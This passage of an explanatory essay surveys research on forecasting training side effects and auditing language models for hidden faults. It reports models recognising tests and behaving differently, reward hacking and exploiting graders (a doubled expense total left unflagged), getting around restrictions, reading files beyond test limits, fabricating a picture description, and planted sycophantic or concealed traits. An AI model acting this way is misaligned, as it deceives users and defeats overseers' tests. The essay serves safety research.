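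The study is weaker evidence about people who read all the data, because its participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and looked beyond the first ten examples in only 35% of trials. More time might have helped. Participants' accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they had some sense of when they were right.

How the researchers chose the data also affects the comparison. The evolutionary search favoured data that could fool a reader model, not data that could fool people. If anything, this should have put GPT-5.6 at a disadvantage, so its lead over hurried experts is probably real. But the 86% depends on the particular mix of datasets, since the researchers deliberately combined some that had been easy for GPT-5.6 models with others that had been hard.

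People also did worst on the datasets that the reader models had gotten wrong. Their accuracy fell from 24 points above chance on the easiest datasets to 5 points on the most surprising ones. A quick check by a person is therefore unlikely to catch much of what a reader model misses.

Every dataset in the study had a side effect, and the participants knew the eight possibilities. A developer with a new dataset has no such list and first needs to know whether the dataset has a side effect at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder task with over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or flattery. Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure more than harmless training does. The answer was yes for about 22% of the questions in the final test.

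Leading models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. On a set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The best of these models had an AUC of only 0.65. Choosing the most likely effect from a list is evidently much easier than judging whether there will be any effect.

Chen and colleagues predicted failures better by dividing the task. One reader model explores the dataset and writes a report on anything in it that might corrupt a model. Another rates how consistently the data pushes towards each kind of failure. A logistic regression then combines the rating for the failure in question, the highest rating for any failure, how often that failure has appeared in other training runs, and how often the model shows it before training. This raised the AUC to 0.80 and accuracy to 69.7%.

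That is a real improvement, but not enough to rely on. Suppose the method is right 70% of the time both when a failure will appear and when it won't. If 22 of 100 possible failures will appear, it would catch about 15 of them and raise about 23 false alarms. The tests also measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the method to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the trained models mostly did better on such questions but showed little sign of improvement in open conversations.

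### Adding the data's average to an untrained model

If the link between data and behaviour lies in the model, it makes sense to use the model to look for it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a way to do this without training. They run the untrained model on the training examples and record its intermediate values at the last token of each one. They average these values in each layer, which gives a list of numbers h, and then ask the model test questions while changing its intermediate values a to

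a + α · h,

where α sets the strength. If the altered model names pandas more often, they predict that a model trained on the data will do so too. The method uses the model's internals, though nobody has to interpret them.

The test used data with hidden preferences, which people and language models had filtered to remove any visible trace of them. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, which read the data, detected the preferences. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

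| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were close. For Reagan, the method got the direction right but predicted a mild bias instead of a near-total one. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply. Training on ordinary data also reduced that rate, to 0.8%, so the fall probably came from fine-tuning itself, an effect that an average of the data can't reproduce. In a larger model, the method predicted 23.2% for pandas, but the actual rate was 63.4%.

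Even the good predictions may overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In one test with Reagan, using 128 training examples, the prediction was 18.2% at a strength of 1, 20.0% at 2 and 11.6% at 3. Someone who doesn't know the outcome needs a rule for choosing the strength in advance, and the best strength varies with the model and the subject.

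The method took 449 seconds on the panda data, while the actual training took 42 minutes on one chip. For a dataset of this size, a developer can train the model and test it, which gives a more reliable answer. The time saved matters more for large datasets, but there a small trial run could mislead. Full fine-tuning on examples about cats had almost no effect with 25,800 examples but a strong effect with 500,000.

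Trial runs and Wang and colleagues' method also both require someone to think of asking about pandas. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to avoid this. They fine-tune copies of one model on several different tasks, using data from the same teacher, and look for a change in the weights that is nearly the same every time. The tasks require different skills, so a shared change probably reflects the teacher's trait. When they amplify that change, the model starts mentioning the trait in unrelated answers. This method recovered animal preferences without any hint about which animal to look for. It requires access to the weights and a separate training run for each task, so it can identify a trait only after a model has learned it.

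## What samples of behaviour miss in large models, and what internals add

Developers who can't predict how a dataset will affect a model can train the model and test it, but a test is only a sample of the model's behaviour. Some faults are too rare to appear in any sample a developer could practically collect. Others appear in the sample but nobody recognises them, and some occur only outside the test.

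### Forecasting rare faults

A tester needs about three million random answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, whereas widely used models answer billions a day. At a billion answers a day, a one-in-a-million fault would occur about a thousand times.

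Even the largest audits are too small to reliably find very rare behaviours. Anthropic ran about 4,100 audit sessions on Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. If each session counts as one try, a behaviour with a rate of 0.01% had a 66% chance of never appearing. Anthropic found behaviour this rare by monitoring its staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights and more safeguards. In fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored outputs, the model got around a restriction to finish a user's task. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of test sessions would be enough for some behaviours, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

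Jones and colleagues try to forecast such faults from small samples. A single answer either shows the fault or doesn't, but every prompt has some probability p of producing it, and testers can measure p even when it is tiny. For a particular harmful answer, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear. The forecast then takes five steps:

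1. Draw m prompts at random from the kind expected in real use, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores. For each, note the share S of all m prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
4. Among n prompts in real use, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share 1/n of prompts reach. Setting S = 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
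5. Convert the score back into a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Because the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is 0.7, the first two rows are measurements, and the rest are forecasts.

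| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Probability that it produces the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 9.1% |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not see the fault, but the worst of a million prompts should produce it about once in 11 tries.

To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but on average it was off by 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A simpler method,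 which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

Many small probabilities can also add up. The chance that at least one of n answers shows the fault is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful behaviour, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous. Forecasts of this combined chance from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

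Most of these results concern the probability of one exact wording. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled many answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The average error in that test was only a factor of about 1.5.

These forecasts are more useful than a report that nothing went wrong in 1,000 tries. But the experiments tested at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and the forecasts are valid only if the prompts in real use are of the same kind as those in the test. People trying to misuse a model will change their prompts when the first ones fail. Someone also has to specify the fault in advance, so the method can't predict one that nobody has thought of.

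### Models that differ only in their random seed

Such a forecast applies to one trained model. Another model trained the same way on the same data might have different faults. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data.

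They distinguish this from a shortcut that improves accuracy on the data, such as using the hospital to predict pneumonia from X-rays. A model that ignored the hospital would have scored worse on held-out images, so every model trained for accuracy on that data should learn the shortcut. If all failures were of this kind, models trained the same way would have the same defects.

D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order of its examples. These choices did not affect the held-out scores. The researchers then ran stress tests. Some compared results across groups within the data, some altered the inputs, for example by adding noise to photographs, and others used matched sets of examples that differed in one respect. Models with equal held-out scores performed differently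 on these tests in every application the researchers tried: photographs, medical images, language and health records.

A model with two weights shows how a random seed can matter. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the right answer is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data. Any weights that add up to 1 then give perfect predictions on that data. Because the inputs are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value, which the seed sets.

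| Starting weights | Weights after training | Prediction when x₁ = x₂ = 1 | Prediction when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| −0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The second model relies mainly on the wrong feature, but only an input that separates x₁ from x₂ reveals this, as with size and rooms in the house-price models.

Models can learn different rules from identical data, which limits what anyone can learn about a model by reading its training data. For the same reason, a stress test result applies only to the version tested, and developers should repeat the test after retraining. But a model with the right rule may be among those with the best held-out scores, so choosing it need not reduce accuracy.

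### Mistakes that reviewers cannot recognise

A measured error rate also depends on how many mistakes the reviewer recognises. If a model is wrong at a rate e, and the reviewer recognises a share d of its mistakes, the measured rate is e × d. Suppose the measured rate is 10% for an old model and 5% for a new one. The new model may make half as many mistakes, or it may make just as many while the reviewer recognises only half as many of them. A larger sample can't separate these explanations, because it only makes the estimate of e × d more precise.

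The ImageNet panel could settle most of its hard cases by looking things up. That is much harder with a long computer program or a technical argument that few people can check. Developers can estimate d by planting known mistakes, as Anthropic did when it measured how many reward hacks its automated review caught. However, they can only plant mistakes they know how to make, and these may be easier to recognise than the rest.

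A reviewer weaker than the model being trained can miss flaws in the training tasks, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has a model search each task for possible reward hacks before using it for training. The older, less capable models that checked the computer tasks for Mythos 5.1 missed loopholes such as a reward for guessing login details. Anthropic later judged that about half of the computer tasks either rewarded reward hacking or made it possible.

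Lack of skill was one cause, but Anthropic had also not rechecked old tasks after improving its procedure. The company has since found that weaker models catch more of the loopholes if they get much more computing time and better instructions.

### Tests that a model can tell from real use

The failures described so far would occur even if a model behaved the same way in tests and in real use. Recent language models can often distinguish the two, and if that changes their behaviour, test results do not represent how they behave in real use. Running more tests would then only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

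The UK AI Security Institute measured how well models can tell real use from artificial imitations by giving them paired records of each and asking which was which. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 includes the results.

| Model | Pairs identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88% |
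| Claude Opus 5 | 95% |

Opus 5 mentioned without being asked that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of the Institute's main test sessions, so searching its written reasoning for such remarks would be a poor measure of its ability to recognise tests. These tests looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. Opus 5 did well in them, but the Institute said it could not be confident that the model would behave the same way in real use.

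A model that can recognise a test may not act on that knowledge, and measuring the effect on its behaviour requires access to its internals. Anthropic measured this effect in an earlier version of Claude Opus 4.8. In the simplest case, it ran the model on two prompts, one stating that an AI was being tested in a simulated conversation and the other stating that it was having a conversation. It then subtracted one set of the model's intermediate values from the other to get a list of numbers representing the difference. The researchers made two more such lists, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed.

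They first measured how strongly each list showed up in different transcripts. Test sessions built from real coding work at Anthropic came closest to real sessions. About 30% of them scored no higher than the median real session, compared with the 50% expected if the two kinds were indistinguishable. Other test sessions scored considerably higher.

The researchers then weakened the signal while the model worked, by changing its intermediate values a to

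a − 0.10 · v,

with v scaled to the typical size of the values in the model's middle layer. They did this in 200 audit scenarios. The model mentioned being tested less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased by an amount that Anthropic calls moderate. The largest increases were in deceiving users, helping with misuse, leaving out important facts, and reasoning that did not match the final answer. Power-seeking and self-preservation, which had been almost absent, remained rare.

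Some of this increase came from damage to the model. As a control, the researchers subtracted lists made from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. This also increased misaligned behaviour, but by less. All the changes made the model's answers worse in general, particularly the one related to monitoring. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model's written reasoning often included a concern that its final answer did not take into account, which could be a sign of damage or lower honesty.

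Anthropic concludes that recognising a test may make Opus 4.8 slightly more honest and thorough. That seems fair, and if it is right, the ordinary audit scores are a little too favourable. The effect may be smaller in a typical audit, because the model mentioned being tested more often than usual in the 200 scenarios.

Later models react to tests more often. In newer audits, an investigator model with access to the audited model's internals examines each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internals link awareness of a test to a particular choice the audited model made. Cheema gives the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

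| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures can't be used to correct the audit scores. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little or nothing about the size or even the direction of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Both directions are possible. In the review of Mythos 5.1, the internals sometimes indicated that the model had taken a scenario for a fake test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. Such a model might behave better in real use than in the test. In other cases, it apparently recognised the test, did not mention it, and behaved well.

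### Reasoning that does not appear in the text

Anthropic has also searched the internals for thoughts about graders that the model does not write down. It used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's intermediate values at one word into a short description. The autoencoder learns to write descriptions from which another network can reconstruct the original values.

Anthropic translated Claude Opus 4.8's internal values into text at 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of reinforcement learning sessions. A reader model then judged whether each description concerned a grader or scoring rules. In about 5% of the sessions, Anthropic found signs that the model was representing one of these even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. The true share may be higher because the method examines only a small part of each session.

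Most of these thoughts do not seem to have led to cheating. A second reader model classified 0.5% of all sessions as ones in which the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. Anthropic found a rate of roughly 0.1% when it reviewed transcripts for speculation about how to satisfy a grader. The two methods used different definitions, and the 0.5% includes sessions in which the prompt mentioned grading, so the comparison suggests that the transcripts leave something out but does not show how much.

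In one case, Claude Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and note the overlap. At the same point, descriptions of its internals included the thought that "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the doubled total without a note. Someone reading only the transcript could see that the note was missing and might blame carelessness, but the internals suggest that the model may have left it out because it expected the grader not to care.

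That explanation is still uncertain, because a language model writes the descriptions and can write something plausible that is not in the values. Anthropic has some evidence from other early experiments that the grader thoughts are real, but it does not trust the method to give exact rates.

### Asking auditors to find a planted trait

To compare methods fairly, researchers need models whose faults they already know. They can train a model to have a secret trait and then ask auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such experiments with human teams. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025), three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective connected with reward hacking. In the other experiment, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors tried to identify models that deliberately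 did badly on tests, but the models' answers alone were not enough.

Four teams are too few to rank methods, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh each time. They had it investigate 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 traits, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

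The researchers planted each trait in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the trait, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the trait. Many of these models admitted the trait when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One form of this training used only examples of answers that revealed nothing. A stricter form, called KTO, also penalised answers that revealed the trait.

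In each run, the auditor could chat with the model and use one additional tool. The auditor then made ten guesses, and another model decided whether any of them described the trait. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. The table shows how often some of the auditors succeeded.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text outside a chat | 58.0% |
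| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model has to begin its answer with given words | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's intermediate values to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. They worked this well only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, it succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs where the plain-text tool was available in this form, the auditor never used it.

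These tools probably worked because they got the model to reproduce something like its training data. The plain-text tool did best on models that had learned from documents, where the version with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time. Another trait was giving Anthropic's researchers only praise. When a model with this trait had to write the user's next message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the trait in 29 of 32 runs across two versions of the model. None of the tools that used internals helped with this trait.

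Those tools helped in some cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. An auditor with chat alone found this in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight with a list of features from one of those tools, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's intermediate values into many separate features, some with a recognisable meaning. The list included regulation and criticism of government. A tool that answers questions about intermediate values in words led to 14 successes, and two of the text-based tools led to 15.

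| Type of model | Chat alone | Average over five tools that use internals |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from documents, milder training against confessing | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Learned from conversations, milder training against confessing | 33.5% | 34.4% |

On models given the stricter training, the auditor did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average with tools that used internals than with chat alone. The most difficult models had the stricter training and had learned from conversations, and no tool improved the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points. Results on easy models may therefore be a poor guide to how an auditor would do with one that hides its faults well.

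The auditor was responsible for some of these failures. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks, and its features about the input and output format of programming problems were a good clue. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Changing the numbers inside a model to make it more honest often led it to admit to faults it didn't have, and the auditor then followed false leads. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the same clues. The results measure how useful the tools were to this auditor, and the tools may provide more information than it was able to use.

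### Whether planted traits are easier to find

Planted traits are probably easier to find than natural ones. Each model in AuditBench was trained briefly on one trait, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of the internals. A natural fault may come from many scattered examples and cause no such change. The auditor also knew there was something to find. And the trait always had a short description, because someone had to write one to plant it. Tülu 3's habit of replying with code to questions containing the word "elucidate" would be much harder to guess.

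Other differences make planted traits a harder test than natural faults. The researchers trained their models not to reveal the planted trait, while most models have not been trained to hide their natural faults. Murray and colleagues, for example, found Tülu 3's faults in its ordinary answers. An auditor looking for a planted trait also gets no credit for finding a real fault that the researchers did not plant, though in practice that would be a success.

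It isn't clear which set of differences matters more for a leading commercial model, so the success rates are a poor estimate of how many natural faults an audit would find. They are better evidence about which tools to try, though even the ranking of the tools changed with the training method, and the main results all come from one base model.

### The case for behaviour and the case for internals

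People found most of the faults described in earlier sections, from the pneumonia network's shortcut to Tülu 3's accidental habits, by studying the models' answers or training data. These methods need few resources and work on models whose weights are secret, and others can check the results by asking the same questions. Even at Anthropic, which has full access to its models, someone reading transcripts noticed that training was rewarding the wrong behaviour in computer tasks. An outside partner discovered that Fable 5.1 had read files beyond the limits of a test in one of thousands of trials.

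Tools that read internals have a less impressive record so far, and they take more work to use. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of two such tools in several stages before an auditor could use it. Interpreting internals also requires observing behaviour. Anthropic could tell that part of its result on test awareness came from damage to the model only by comparing the model's behaviour under control changes.

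The argument for reading internals is that behavioural tests can't distinguish two models that give the same answers in every test. The training data can't always distinguish them either, since D'Amour's models learned different rules from the same data. If one model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, there may be no test that distinguishes it from the other. Monitoring real use could still expose it, but only after it had misbehaved. The difference must be in the weights, and in principle it can be simple to read there. In the two-weight model, anyone who can see the weights 0.7 and 0.3 knows what the model will do when the inputs disagree.

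This argument is sound, but it assumes that someone can read the model's internals. Current tools reveal only part of them, and the tools did not help with the AuditBench models that hid their traits best. The experiments also did not include a model that behaves perfectly in every test and badly in real use, which is the case the argument is about. The tools have done more to explain behaviour that people could already see, such as the doubled receipt, than to reveal faults that had left no trace in any answer.

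Anthropic combines evidence from behaviour and internals. While training Opus 4.8, it used a sparse autoencoder to watch for features related to cheating, deception and distress. A program grouped similar transcripts in which one of these features was unusually active, and people read the most worrying cases. They found solutions written to pass one narrow test, and reasoning that switched back and forth between answers. Anthropic corrected some of the training problems behind such behaviour.

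It also tried the reverse, starting from transcripts that already looked bad and then examining the internals. In one transcript, a user asked the model to describe a picture without attaching one, and the model described it anyway. Its written reasoning never mentioned the missing picture, so the text alone could not show whether the model had detected the problem. A feature for missing attachments was active while the model reasoned, which suggests that it had detected the problem and still made up a description.
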